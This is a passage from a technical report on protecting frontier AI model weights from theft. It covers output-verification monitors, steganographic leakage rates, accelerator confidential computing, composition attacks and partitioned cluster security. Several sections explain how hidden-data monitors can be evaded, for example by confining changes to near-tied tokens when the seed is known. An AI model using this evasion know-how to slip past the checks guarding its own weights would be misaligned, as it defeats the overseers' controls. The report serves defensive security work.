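Using the full 166 kilobits would turn the answers into gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. A careful attacker hides data by choosing among words the model could plausibly have written. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking data, and it lowers the rate considerably. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that one such attack carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token in tests on four models. On the example server, that would be 1,000 to 1,800 bits per second.

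### Checking outputs against a trusted copy

The company can check answers for hidden data because it can reproduce them. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should pick almost exactly the same tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a system that works as follows:

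1. A gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server reruns a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification server scores how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token, and security staff investigate suspicious answers.

The verification server can check all the tokens of an answer in parallel, so checking costs much less than generating.

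Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change which of two tokens is chosen, and an attacker can hide data in that choice. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. If each of those offers two choices, it can carry one bit, so an answer can carry an average of about 0.02 bits per token. The example server's hidden output would then fall from a maximum of 166,000 bits per second to 200. This is a simplified estimate, and an attacker might find prompts that produce more of these tokens.

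Their measured limit is less optimistic but still useful. On a model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity without being flagged. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. This assumes that the weights can't be compressed. If the attacker first shrank them eightfold, 200 days would become 25.

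The scheme also assumes that the attacker has no side channels, cannot alter the log or predict the sample, and has not compromised the verification server. That server holds a copy of the weights too, so it needs at least as much protection as the inference server.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues worked on the patient attacker, who leaves little evidence in any single answer. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatched token, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone means little. Most honest mismatches occur where two tokens were nearly tied. The monitor therefore keeps seven running scores, each for mismatches above a different gap between the top two tokens. After each response, it multiplies each score by:

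```
1 + λ(A − q)
```

Here A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is an upper estimate of the fraction of honest responses that contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean response multiplies it by 0.8. When 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch, the average factor is 1, so the score does not tend to grow. An attack that adds mismatches pushes the score up. The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the prompts and software stay like those used for calibration.

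The monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An intruder who knew the seed could confine the changes to near-ties and was much harder to detect. On one model, the monitor typically needed 85 responses to detect a leak of 0.026 bits per token. On another, it had not detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token when the test ended at 250 responses.

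At a leak rate of 0.030 bits per token, one example server would need more than 800 years to leak the full weights. Ten thousand such servers together would need about a month. Leaking a 256-bit key would take roughly 8,500 tokens, which one server produces in less than a second.

A separation kernel could make the attack harder by keeping the seed in a partition that the inference engine cannot read. The engine would send its probabilities to a small trusted program, which would choose the token. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a similar arrangement, in which the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. The drawback is that the two partitions would have to exchange data for every token.

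### Limiting physical leaks from a data center

Output checking does nothing about radio, sound or electrical signals. MIRI's survey asks how tightly a data center could limit these, though for another purpose: inspectors checking whether a country's AI chips comply with a treaty. It relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data that any noisy channel can carry:

```
C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)
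```

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Shielding weakens the signal and jamming adds noise. With 1 megahertz of bandwidth and a signal one hundredth as powerful as the noise, the capacity is about 14 kilobits per second.

MIRI estimates that shielding, filters, jamming and sensors could limit hidden leaks from a group of eight server racks to a few kilobits per second. The equipment would cost roughly 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks, not counting guards and inspections. At 5 kilobits per second, the trillion-parameter model would take about 50 years to leak, or about six years if compressed eightfold.

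The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built and attacked a prototype. It also assumes an opponent who loses if inspectors catch them once, whereas a spy who steals the weights has succeeded even if the company finds out the next day. The survey is therefore better evidence that the equipment is affordable than that it would stop a state. Thiergart and colleagues already call for shielded racks for machines that process the most sensitive models, and a hardware limit on outgoing data.

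### Which channels deserve the effort

Securing the permitted output, meaning the model's answers, should take priority over reducing cache leaks, because the output has far more capacity than the leaks measured between programs and using it requires no special equipment. A hardware cap limits the total output, and output checking limits how much of that total an attacker can use undetected.

No practical limit on channel speed would protect keys. For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak, the company would have to hold every channel below one bit per 34 hours. It should instead keep long-lived keys in separate hardware that never releases them to a partition, and avoid leaving encrypted copies of the weights where an intruder could collect them.

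The acceptable rate for the remaining channels between partitions depends on how many servers leak to the same receiver. Suppose the company wants a theft to take at least ten years and assumes the weights can be compressed to one bit per parameter. A single server could then leak about 3,200 bits per second, more than any processor attack in the table achieved. Across 10,000 servers, the limit falls to about 0.3 bits per second each, below the Orange Book's lower threshold. Few operators could show that every shared cache and power supply meets that limit. It would be easier to cap the total data that the research tooling can send out of the data center, so that an attacker who collects the leaked pieces still cannot get them out quickly.

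## Where accelerators and their drivers would go

The largest difference between an AI host and an aircraft computer is the AI host's reliance on accelerators. An aircraft computer can do its critical work on the processor that the separation kernel controls, but a frontier model does most of its computing on accelerators, which have their own memory, firmware and work queues. The accelerator driver is many times larger than a separation kernel, and an AI company has to decide which side of the partition boundary it belongs on.

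### The path of one computation

NVIDIA keeps part of its driver secret, so Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, had to reconstruct what it sends to the accelerator. Suppose an inference engine needs to multiply two matrices that are already in the accelerator's memory:

1. The engine calls a function in CUDA, NVIDIA's library for programming its accelerators.
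2. The user-mode driver, a closed-source library loaded into the engine's own process, translates the call into hardware commands and writes them to a buffer.
3. The driver adds an entry to a queue, giving the address and length of the new commands.
4. It writes the queue's number to a "doorbell", a register on the accelerator that the process can reach as if it were ordinary memory.
5. The accelerator fetches the queue entry and the commands by DMA, then passes them to the circuits that compute or copy data.
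6. When the work is done, the accelerator writes an agreed number to an agreed address, where the engine is waiting for it.

There is also a kernel driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges. It sets up the queues and memory mappings beforehand and is not involved in most individual computations. It sends management requests to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the accelerator that runs NVIDIA's firmware.

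Leaving the operating system out of each computation saves time, but the commands would also bypass a separation kernel. To capture such commands, Yan and colleagues changed the kernel driver so that the doorbell write landed in an ordinary page of memory and paused the process. They copied the commands and then forwarded the write to the real doorbell. A guard could use the same method to check commands before the accelerator receives them. It would have to interrupt the engine at every submission and parse NVIDIA's command format, so it would be slow and hard to keep small.

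### How large the software is

| Software | Size |
|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines |
| Xen, a widely used hypervisor | About 200,000 lines |
| NVIDIA's open kernel driver, October 2025 | Over 935,000 lines |
| GSP firmware for three generations of NVIDIA GPU, 2023 | 62 MB of binary files |
| Firmware for all NVIDIA GPUs and system chips, November 2026 | 104 MB of binary files |

The figure for Xen comes from *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), and the one for the driver comes from a blog post, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*. The firmware sizes come from Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* and Arch Linux's package listing for *linux-firmware-nvidia 20261124-1* (2026). Any one server needs only some of these firmware files, and much of the kernel driver supports chips that the server does not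 contain.

The kernel driver is roughly 80 to 90 times the size of seL4. By the rule of thumb Heiser cites, one to three bugs per thousand lines, it would have 900 to 2,800 bugs. The closed-source user-mode driver adds an unknown number.

Phoronix notes that the GSP firmware has no stable interface, so each new driver version comes with revised firmware. An operator who installs a driver update therefore also replaces trusted code on the chip, and any evaluation of the old driver and firmware no longer applies.

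### Keeping the driver with the weights

The simplest arrangement puts the driver in the same partition as the loader and the inference engine. The separation kernel assigns the accelerator to that partition, and the IOMMU stops the accelerator from reaching any other partition's memory.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended Google's pKVM so that a protected virtual machine on a phone-class chip could take exclusive control of the chip's small built-in accelerator. The manufacturer's driver ran unmodified inside the virtual machine. Removing everything the model did not need reduced the virtual machine's image to 17.4 MB.

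An AI server would need a much larger image, since the GSP firmware alone is several times that size. Moon and colleagues also had to add the IOMMU's driver and everything it depends on to the trusted computing base. They assume the accelerator can be reset to a known state, because otherwise one program's data could remain on it when the next program runs.

The drawback of this arrangement is that a flaw anywhere in the accelerator driver could expose the weights. However, the research tooling cannot call the driver directly. An attacker who controlled the tooling would have to send a prompt through the guard that made the inference engine misuse the driver, which is much harder than attacking the driver from a program on the same operating system. A state could avoid this by tampering with a driver update before the company installed it. Its code would then run beside the weights, and only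 the guard could stop it from sending them out.

### Giving the driver its own partition

MILS designers usually put a large, untrusted driver in its own partition. This works for a network card because the card can send data that is already encrypted, without ever decrypting it. Encryption can't protect model weights from an accelerator in the same way, because the accelerator has to decrypt them to compute with them.

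Suppose the loader encrypts the weights, the driver's partition passes the ciphertext to the accelerator, and the accelerator decrypts it. The driver has never handled plaintext, but on an ordinary accelerator it could still get the weights in two ways. It could order the accelerator to copy them into one of the driver's own buffers, which the IOMMU would allow because the accelerator needs access to those buffers for normal work. The driver could also read the accelerator's memory directly through a range of addresses that the hardware provides for the purpose. The IOMMU does not check these reads because they come from the processor, and it only controls devices' access to the host's memory.

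The separation kernel can deny other partitions access to those addresses, but the accelerator's driver normally needs that access. Putting the driver in a separate partition would still protect secrets that stay in the loader's memory, such as a decryption key, but it would protect the weights only if the accelerator itself rejected some of the driver's commands.

Reducing the trusted part of the driver would help. *Glider* (2014) moved much of the driver for two older graphics chips into a library, which cut the privileged code that every program had to trust by 47% for a Radeon chip and 43% for an Intel one. A similar reduction would still leave about half a million lines of NVIDIA's kernel driver in the trusted part, far too many to verify.

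### NVIDIA's confidential computing

In the third arrangement, the accelerator enforces its own isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a version in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The host only forwards encrypted data, so none of its software has to be trusted to keep the weights secret.

NVIDIA's confidential computing goes part of the way. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation of accelerators, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, investigated how it works on a Hopper model, the H100. The accelerator starts in four stages:

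1. A security processor on the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the GSP firmware and then starts it.
2. The kernel driver, which runs in a protected virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GSP. The two derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall on the accelerator blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.
4. The accelerator signs a report on its firmware and settings, and a program in the virtual machine compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.

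From then on, the accelerator encrypts anything it copies from protected memory to the host. The host can read only the shared buffers that the encrypted data passes through. Programs on the accelerator that use protected memory cannot write to any other memory.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly four million positions in the accelerator's register space. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exposed ones are dangerous.

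They then examined the routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the accelerator:

| Route | What a hostile host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Management requests to the GSP | The contents are encrypted, but the host can track requests and might reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes can reveal its size |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see a pointer showing the current position in the report buffer |
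| Memory shared automatically between processor and accelerator | Some queue entries and completion signals are unprotected |
| Wiping of freed memory | Completion signals are unprotected |
| Transfers made through CUDA | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the known weaknesses reveals the weights directly. But Gu and colleagues could not assess the CUDA route, which matters most because inference engines normally load weights through it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed details of management requests and hiding the timing differences.

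The larger limitation is in the design, because the driver holds the keys and shares the protected virtual machine with a guest operating system and the inference engine. NVIDIA has therefore removed the host's hypervisor from the trusted part but left the driver in it. This is in effect the first arrangement, with the driver beside the weights, plus encryption to protect them from the host. Gu and colleagues warn that a compromise of the virtual machine also undermines the accelerator's protection, so attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines, such as SKYFALL and Mior, would matter here.

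Outsiders can at least inspect part of the driver. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, confidential computing works only with the open version of the kernel modules, which is also the only version that supports Blackwell (the generation after Hopper) and later chips.

The current generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every bus in it encrypts data in transit. Connections to machines outside the rack need separate protection. A rack-sized domain is a big practical improvement because a frontier model needs many accelerators, and the platform that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one at a time.

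Vera Rubin still seems to rely on the host's processor for security. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA said in a briefing that the processor's confidential computing feature makes the rack-scale environment possible. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* likewise describes protected accelerators paired with protected virtual machines on the processor. NVIDIA now makes both the processor and the accelerator, so an AI company has one fewer supplier to trust, but a flaw or a stolen signing key at NVIDIA could affect both chips.

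### Accelerators that shut out the host

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block the host from sensitive memory under rules that the accelerator controls and that even the host's most privileged software cannot change. The accelerator must cut off the host's access before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it restores access. Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the host processor.

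They point to a research design that comes closer. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that it trusts nothing on the host. A model runs as follows:

1. The model's owner and the user send their data to the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator removes the mappings through which the host could reach the memory it is about to use.
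3. It decrypts the model and data, and checks that the list of tasks and the programs for them match what the model's owner approved.
4. It runs the tasks, encrypts the results and only then lets the host reach the memory that holds them.

The check in the third step is necessary because the host's software still prepares the list of tasks. Without the check, a hostile host could add a task that copies the decrypted weights back to the host.

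Dhar and colleagues needed no new hardware and kept existing AI software such as PyTorch working. But the accelerator's control processor runs a small version of Linux, so the trusted part still contains a general-purpose operating system, now on the chip instead of the host. They also left side channels out of scope. The accelerator had 32 GB of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the experiment did not test the multi-accelerator systems that frontier models need.

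### Harmless operations that leak together

An accelerator that runs only approved programs can still leak information if an attacker chooses the programs' order and inputs. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no defense against it.

Here is an invented example. An accelerator has one approved program that multiplies an input by a matrix of weights, and another that encrypts a result and returns it to the user. Both are necessary for ordinary inference. The attacker poses as a user and supplies the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

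```
[ 2  5 ]   [ 1  0 ]   [ 2  5 ]
[ 7  1 ] × [ 0  1 ] = [ 7  1 ]
```

The result is the weight matrix itself. The second program then encrypts it for the user, who is the attacker. Neither program has a bug, and both have valid signatures.

Checking the whole list of tasks, as Ascend-CC does, would stop this if the approved list never returned the result of a single multiplication. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest fusing many steps into one larger program and verifying that it cannot leak data, alone or in combination with other programs. For example, a fused inference program could accept only prompt text and return only answer text. The host could not insert its own matrix in the middle or take out an intermediate result.

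According to the draft, fusing programs would spare companies from persuading chip makers to add features, though it may complicate their own software. Something must still prevent the host from loading a different program, and on Blackwell that check relies on the host processor. Fusing would also suit interpretability poorly, because researchers need the intermediate results that a fused program hides. Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility for training, fine-tuning and interpretability as an open question. It looks much more practical for a finished model that only answers prompts, because the company could verify one program and use it for months.

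### What the protection costs

| System | Accelerator | Reported effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Rockchip accelerator for phones and small devices | Close to none; one small image-recognition model ran 1.36% faster |
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Data-center GPUs | Up to 98% of normal performance |
| Ascend-CC | Huawei Ascend 910A | 0.91% slower on a model with 125 million parameters, 0.028% slower on one with 8 billion |

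The ASGARD model ran faster because Moon and colleagues also rearranged its work so that the accelerator interrupted the processor 2 times instead of 13. NVIDIA's figure is the seller's own best case.

The slowdown depends on how much data moves between the host and the accelerator. NVIDIA's design encrypts each transfer, passes it through shared buffers, and decrypts it at the other end. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) calls these "bounce buffers". A model that stays in accelerator memory and exchanges short pieces of text should therefore lose little speed. Interpretability work that sends megabytes of activations to the host for every token would probably lose more.

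For inference, performance is not a good reason to reject these protections. The obstacle is getting hardware with stronger protections. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that a company has to ask for them before the chip's design is final.

### Graphics drivers in the cockpit

Avionics engineers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem, because modern cockpit displays need graphics chips. CoreAVI supplies graphics drivers for INTEGRITY-178, PikeOS and LynxOS-178, along with the evidence an aircraft maker needs to show that they meet DO-178C, up to Level A.

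These drivers are feasible because they do much less than ordinary drivers. Vulkan SC, a graphics standard for safety-critical systems, requires developers to compile their graphics programs in advance and reserve memory before the display starts. The driver therefore needs no compiler on the aircraft, and engineers can test every graphics program that will run. Fused AI programs would impose similar requirements.

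The drivers are for embedded graphics chips that draw maps and instruments, and their DO-178C evidence covers accidents rather than theft. An AI company could copy the practice of fixing all programs in advance, but it would need a new driver for its accelerators and a separate argument about secrecy.

### The separation kernel inside NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA runs a separation kernel inside its GPUs. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), which covers a talk by NVIDIA vice president Frans Sijstermans, reports that each NVIDIA chip typically contains 10 to 40 small control processors. NVIDIA uses the same basic software, including the separation kernel, for more than 30 control applications. The kernel lets a safety-certified program run beside an uncertified one, much as in an aircraft.

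AdaCore, which makes programming tools, says NVIDIA built the kernel specifically for these processors and added protections to the hardware. A summary of a security talk by NVIDIA engineers, *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), describes the kernel as formally verified and written in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. An AI company would want to know which properties NVIDIA proved, because a proof that the code cannot crash is much weaker than a proof of noninterference.

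When several virtual machines share one GPU, the management software for each runs in its own partition on the GSP, and the kernel prevents one partition from interfering with another. This gives cloud customers who share a GPU some protection from each other.

The GSP's separation kernel does not separate programs within one virtual machine. If a company ran research code and an inference engine in the same virtual machine, both would use the same GSP partition. The GSP can also access all of the GPU's memory, so its separation kernel and any other GSP firmware with that access are part of the trusted computing base for the weights.

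The GSP's partitions would be useful to an AI company mainly if research tooling and weight-handling code had to share a GPU from separate virtual machines. That should rarely be necessary, because notebooks and job schedulers can run without a GPU, and interpretability code has to work on the weights.

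## Whether partition guarantees extend across a cluster

Companies run a frontier model on accelerators in many servers, which constantly exchange weights and intermediate results. A separation kernel controls only the machine it runs on. If another server can read or write that machine's memory over the network, the kernel's list of permitted flows is incomplete.

MILS designers have worked on extending partition guarantees across machines since the early 2000s. They try to make several machines behave like one large separation kernel, an approach called distributed MILS. Researchers have shown it working on small systems, but it relies on assumptions that don't hold in an ordinary AI cluster.

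### How distributed MILS connects machines

A partitioning communication system links the machines. Beckwith and Vanfleet's *High-Assurance Security/Safety on HPEC Systems* presents it as an extension of MILS to a group of computers. Beckwith's company, Objective Interface Systems, announced a commercial version called PCSexpress, according to *Objective Interface unveils highly secure communications software* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2005).

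The system runs in its own partitions on each machine, and the local kernel ensures that programs can reach the network only through it. The company's patent, Beckwith, Chilton and Marshall (2011), in *Partitioning Communication System*, describes how a message travels over a declared channel:

1. Before any data moves, the two machines check that their configurations are consistent.
2. The endpoints of the channel authenticate each other and agree on a secret key.
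3. The sending endpoint collects data from the program, up to a fixed amount per time slice.
4. If the program supplies less, the endpoint pads the data to the full amount. It then encrypts everything.
5. The receiving endpoint decrypts the data, removes the padding and passes the rest to its program.

In the patent's example, the fixed amount is 30 kilobytes per millisecond. A program that sends 10 kilobytes gets 20 kilobytes of padding, so someone watching the cable cannot tell how much it had to send.

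Encryption also keeps the network driver out of the trusted computing base. In *Design, implementation and verification of MILS systems* (Delange, Pautet and Kordon, 2010), partitions at different security levels share an unverified driver, and each encrypts its data before passing it to the driver.

The second part of distributed MILS is a scheduled network. On ordinary Ethernet, a message may wait behind other traffic, so one program can delay another and signal to it through the delays. Time-triggered Ethernet gives the machines and switches a common clock and a fixed timetable. The timetable might reserve the period from 200 to 210 microseconds in every millisecond for one channel, regardless of traffic on the others. This extends the fixed time windows of an avionics processor to the network.

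A configuration compiler turns a single policy into settings for every kernel and switch. Without one, engineers would have to configure each machine separately, and a mismatch could open an unintended path.

### What the European projects built

The main attempt to combine these parts was D-MILS, a project funded by the European Commission that ran from 2012 to 2015. It joined the LynxSecure separation kernel to time-triggered Ethernet from the Austrian company TTTech. *Distributed MILS (D-MILS)* (Rueß and Tonetta, 2015) described the platform as operational and showed one policy deployed over two machines.

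The Munich research institute fortiss tested the technology on a small electricity grid in which households both use and produce power. D-MILS's *D7.1 Industrial Evaluation* (2015) reports that messages made the round trip in under a millisecond. Setting up the platform for the first time took more than a person-month. The engineers told the compiler to keep the administrator's program off the machines that ran the households' programs. Running on a laptop, the compiler immediately produced a suitable plan that used two of the three available machines.

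But when fortiss ran this test, the compiler could only produce the plan. The steps to turn the plan into configuration files and install the software were unfinished. D-MILS's *Project Reports* describe a sensible way to check those files by reconstructing the policy from them and comparing it with the original.

The project's proofs were about a model of the system. For example, the grid had to disconnect itself within 20 milliseconds of a disturbance. The tools proved that the model disconnected in two steps, but engineers still had to measure how long those steps took on real hardware. For the kernel and network, the project relied on written arguments in an assurance case, a structured document that links each safety or security claim to its evidence.

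The modeling also exposed a leak that separation could not have stopped, because every message used a permitted channel. The households send their power-use plans to a coordinator, which rejects any combination that would overload the line. Suppose the line carries 10 kilowatts and serves two households. If one asks for 6 kilowatts and the coordinator refuses, that household knows the other wants more than 4. DeLong and Rudina (2024), in *MILS Architectural Approach Supporting Trustworthiness of the IIoT Solutions*, report that the researchers found a case like this and proposed a safer design.

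The fixed configuration was a bigger practical problem, because adding a house could mean reprogramming every switch and network card, and the grid would stop until every house had the new settings. The fortiss engineers judged the platform well suited to the equipment inside one house but unrealistic for the whole grid. They recommended extending it to support systems that change while running.

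A successor project, CITADEL, did this. Its platform can change its configuration at runtime, but only in ways that a policy permits, and designers have to prove that each change leaves the rest of the system unaffected. The Austrian company Frequentis used the platform to demonstrate communications for a remotely operated air traffic control tower, with two operator positions and several remote sites.

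The D-MILS project said LynuxWorks (now Lynx) and TTTech would license the platform's components commercially. DeLong and Rudina knew of no public MILS platform that combined ordinary processors with GPUs. The published demonstrations are therefore useful as designs but provide little evidence about clusters with thousands of accelerators.

### Rushby's condition for combining components

Even if every machine in a cluster has a certified kernel, someone still has to show that the machines are secure together. *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) proposes that evaluators base this judgment mostly on their earlier work on each component. The paper calls this a "bold idea" and notes that partitioned avionics systems are not certified that way. American aviation authorities, for instance, certify only whole airplanes,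 engines and propellers. Rushby explains that dangerous failures come more often from unexpected interactions between components than from a fault in one of them.

Rushby calls a kernel or network "composable" if the programs sharing it behave exactly as they would with separate hardware. The condition for combining two such components is:

```
composable(A) and composable(B)  yields  composable(A + B)
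```

Here A + B means the two components working together. Rushby called this property additive composability and left its mathematical foundations to later reports. The argument also assumes that components interact only through declared paths.

A common feature of AI clusters shows how the condition can fail. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor:

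1. A program on machine B registers a region of memory with its network card and receives a numeric key for it.
2. The program sends the region's address and key to machine A.
3. A's card sends data labeled with that address and key.
4. B's card checks the key and writes the data straight into memory, which may be an accelerator's own memory.

B's kernel can intervene only in the first step. Suppose its policy bars all other programs from writing to the weight-handling partition. The kernel enforces this against every local program, and the network card delivers every message with a valid key to the right address. Both components work correctly, but together they let a program on A write to the partition in violation of the policy.

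The receiving machine's IOMMU can restrict the network card to certain regions of memory, but it cannot distinguish writes from different remote machines. To satisfy Rushby's condition, the card must enforce the same list of permitted flows as the kernel, and evaluators have to examine the two together.

### Which assumptions an AI cluster breaks

RDMA breaks the assumption that the local kernel controls every path into a partition. A network card can partly compensate by holding a list of the machines in each job and rejecting traffic from any other machine. The operator must manage the card from outside the host, as AWS does with its Nitro Cards, because an attacker who controlled the host could otherwise edit the list. These lists usually separate jobs from each other, but a MILS policy would also have to separate programs within a job.

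A second assumption, that a small trusted program can handle each message, fails because accelerator links are too fast. The channel in the patent carries 30 kilobytes per millisecond, or 30 megabytes per second. An accelerator in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack can send about 1.8 terabytes per second to its neighbors, 60,000 times as much. Only hardware can encrypt data at that rate, and no software guard could inspect the contents.

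A fixed timetable for messages would also be difficult. Training repeats a similar pattern at every step, but many current models send each piece of text to different "expert" parts of the network, so the amount of traffic between accelerators depends on the text. Reserving enough time for the worst case would leave fast links idle. An operator can reduce the risk by giving a job whole racks, so that no other job shares its links or can observe delays on them.

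Distributed MILS also assumes that engineers fix the policy before the machines start. In an AI cluster, a scheduler assigns machines to new jobs every day, and someone has to update the network cards' lists each time. If the scheduler does this, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who took it over could add a hostile machine to the job that holds the weights.

| Feature of an AI cluster | Encrypted links | Cards that enforce tenancy | Fixed allocation |
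|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | Stop outsiders from reading or forging traffic, but not members of the job | Restore control between jobs | Limits which machines are ever in the same job |
| Very fast links | Restore secrecy on the wire, but not padding or inspection | Check a message's source and destination, not its content | Removes neighbors who could observe the timing |
| Daily rescheduling | No help | Help only if a trusted program updates them | Restores a fixed policy |

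With fixed allocation, the company could still let the scheduler choose jobs, but only within a group of racks reserved for work with the weights. The boundary around the group would stay fixed, so engineers could check it once, but the reserved racks could not take other work when idle.

### The state of link encryption

Within a rack, NVIDIA has offered encryption on NVLink, its connection between accelerators, since the Blackwell generation. Its Vera Rubin platform encrypts every bus in the rack. AMD backs UALink, an open alternative whose first specification, released in April 2025, includes encryption and authentication.

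Network cards handle encryption between racks. NVIDIA's recent cards can encrypt Ethernet traffic in hardware with established standards such as IPsec. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and scientific computing that AMD also supports, defines its own encryption for traffic between cards. A specification does not guarantee that a particular product encrypts its links, so a buyer has to check that the chips support encryption and that the operator has turned it on.

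The extra data is a small addition when packets are large. If encryption adds 40 bytes to each packet, it increases the size of a 4,096-byte packet by about 1% and a 256-byte packet by about 16%.

Managing the keys is harder. A job with 512 accelerators has 130,816 possible pairs, and giving each pair its own key means creating and storing that many keys. A single key for the whole job is much simpler, but an attacker who steals it from one machine can decrypt all of the job's traffic.

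Encryption also conflicts with a technique that speeds up training by having switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. A switch cannot do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers, so the operator must either let the switch decrypt the data, which adds it to the trusted computing base, or give up the technique.

### One compromised host among 64

Suppose a 64-node job runs a model with one terabyte of weights, split evenly so that each node stores 15.6 gigabytes. An attacker completely controls one node's host.

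The data an attacker can read depends first on how the job divides the work. In some jobs, each node keeps its own share of the weights and sends only activations to the others. But in fully sharded training, each node gathers every layer's weights from the other nodes just before using them. With eight network cards, each running at 400 gigabits per second, a node can receive a terabyte of weights in about 2.5 seconds.

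| Arrangement | What the host can read if nodes exchange only activations | What it can read in fully sharded training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RDMA | Its own 15.6 GB, the activations it receives and any memory that other nodes have opened to it | All the weights |
| Encrypted links, with the keys on the host | The same | All the weights |
| Network cards that enforce job boundaries | The same, but nothing from other jobs | All the weights |
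| Fixed allocation | The same, with the same share of the weights every day | All the weights |
| Distributed MILS, with this node's kernel compromised | Its own 15.6 GB and whatever its declared channels carry | All the weights |
| Encrypted links, with accelerators that hold the keys and shut out the host | Only the size and timing of messages | Only the size and timing of messages |

Encrypting the links gives little protection when the host holds the keys, because the compromised host is a legitimate member of the job. Distributed MILS protects more if nodes exchange only activations, since the kernels and network cards on the other 63 nodes still block requests outside the declared channels. It cannot help with fully sharded training, where the policy must allow every node to receive all the weights.

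Fixed allocation matters more over time. Suppose the company runs a finished model and the scheduler gives each node a random share of the weights every day. After d days, the compromised host can expect to have seen this fraction of the model:

```
1 − (63/64)ᵈ
```

That is half of the model after 44 days and 94% after 180. If the node always keeps the same share, the fraction stays at 1/64, about 1.6%.

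Accelerators protect the weights in both kinds of job only if they shut out the host and refuse to run any program that would return the weights to it. NVIDIA's confidential computing does not meet this requirement because the driver holds the keys. An attacker who broke into the driver's protected virtual machine during fully sharded training could still collect the whole model from one node.

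## Why certified separation kernels stayed in avionics and defense

D-MILS was one of several attempts to take partitioned designs beyond aircraft and military equipment. Years earlier, the NSA and Green Hills Software had each tried to bring strong isolation to ordinary office computers, but it never became common there. An AI company would face some of the same obstacles, although it is a very different buyer.

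### NetTop

In 1999 an NSA advisory board warned that Windows and other commercial software had come to dominate the government's most sensitive systems. It gave the agency's researchers a year to find a way to use such software safely. They developed NetTop, a PC that ran several copies of Windows at once, each in its own virtual machine and connected to a network at a single security level. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, its inventors, Meushaw and Simard, explain why it spread so slowly.

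NetTop used VMware's commercial hypervisor instead of a separation kernel. The hypervisor ran on SELinux, a version of Linux to which the NSA had added stricter access controls. Meushaw and Simard credit MILS with very strong isolation, but MILS products of the time could not run Windows, so they were of little use to office workers.

The NSA had seven analysts attack NetTop for ten weeks with full control of one virtual machine. They could crash that machine, but the host and the other virtual machines kept running. In another test in 2001, fifteen trainee network specialists spent twelve weeks on a version connected to two networks. Some of them expected to find major flaws, but the group found none serious enough to stop the project.

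The NSA directorate that developed and endorsed security products still thought NetTop was too weak, and a September 10, 2001 meeting about its future ended without a decision. After the next day's attacks, US Central Command needed access to many allied networks and was running short of space and power for separate PCs. The NSA quickly built it a version of NetTop that could reach six networks from one desk. Limited space and power also give aircraft designers a reason to put several systems on one processor.

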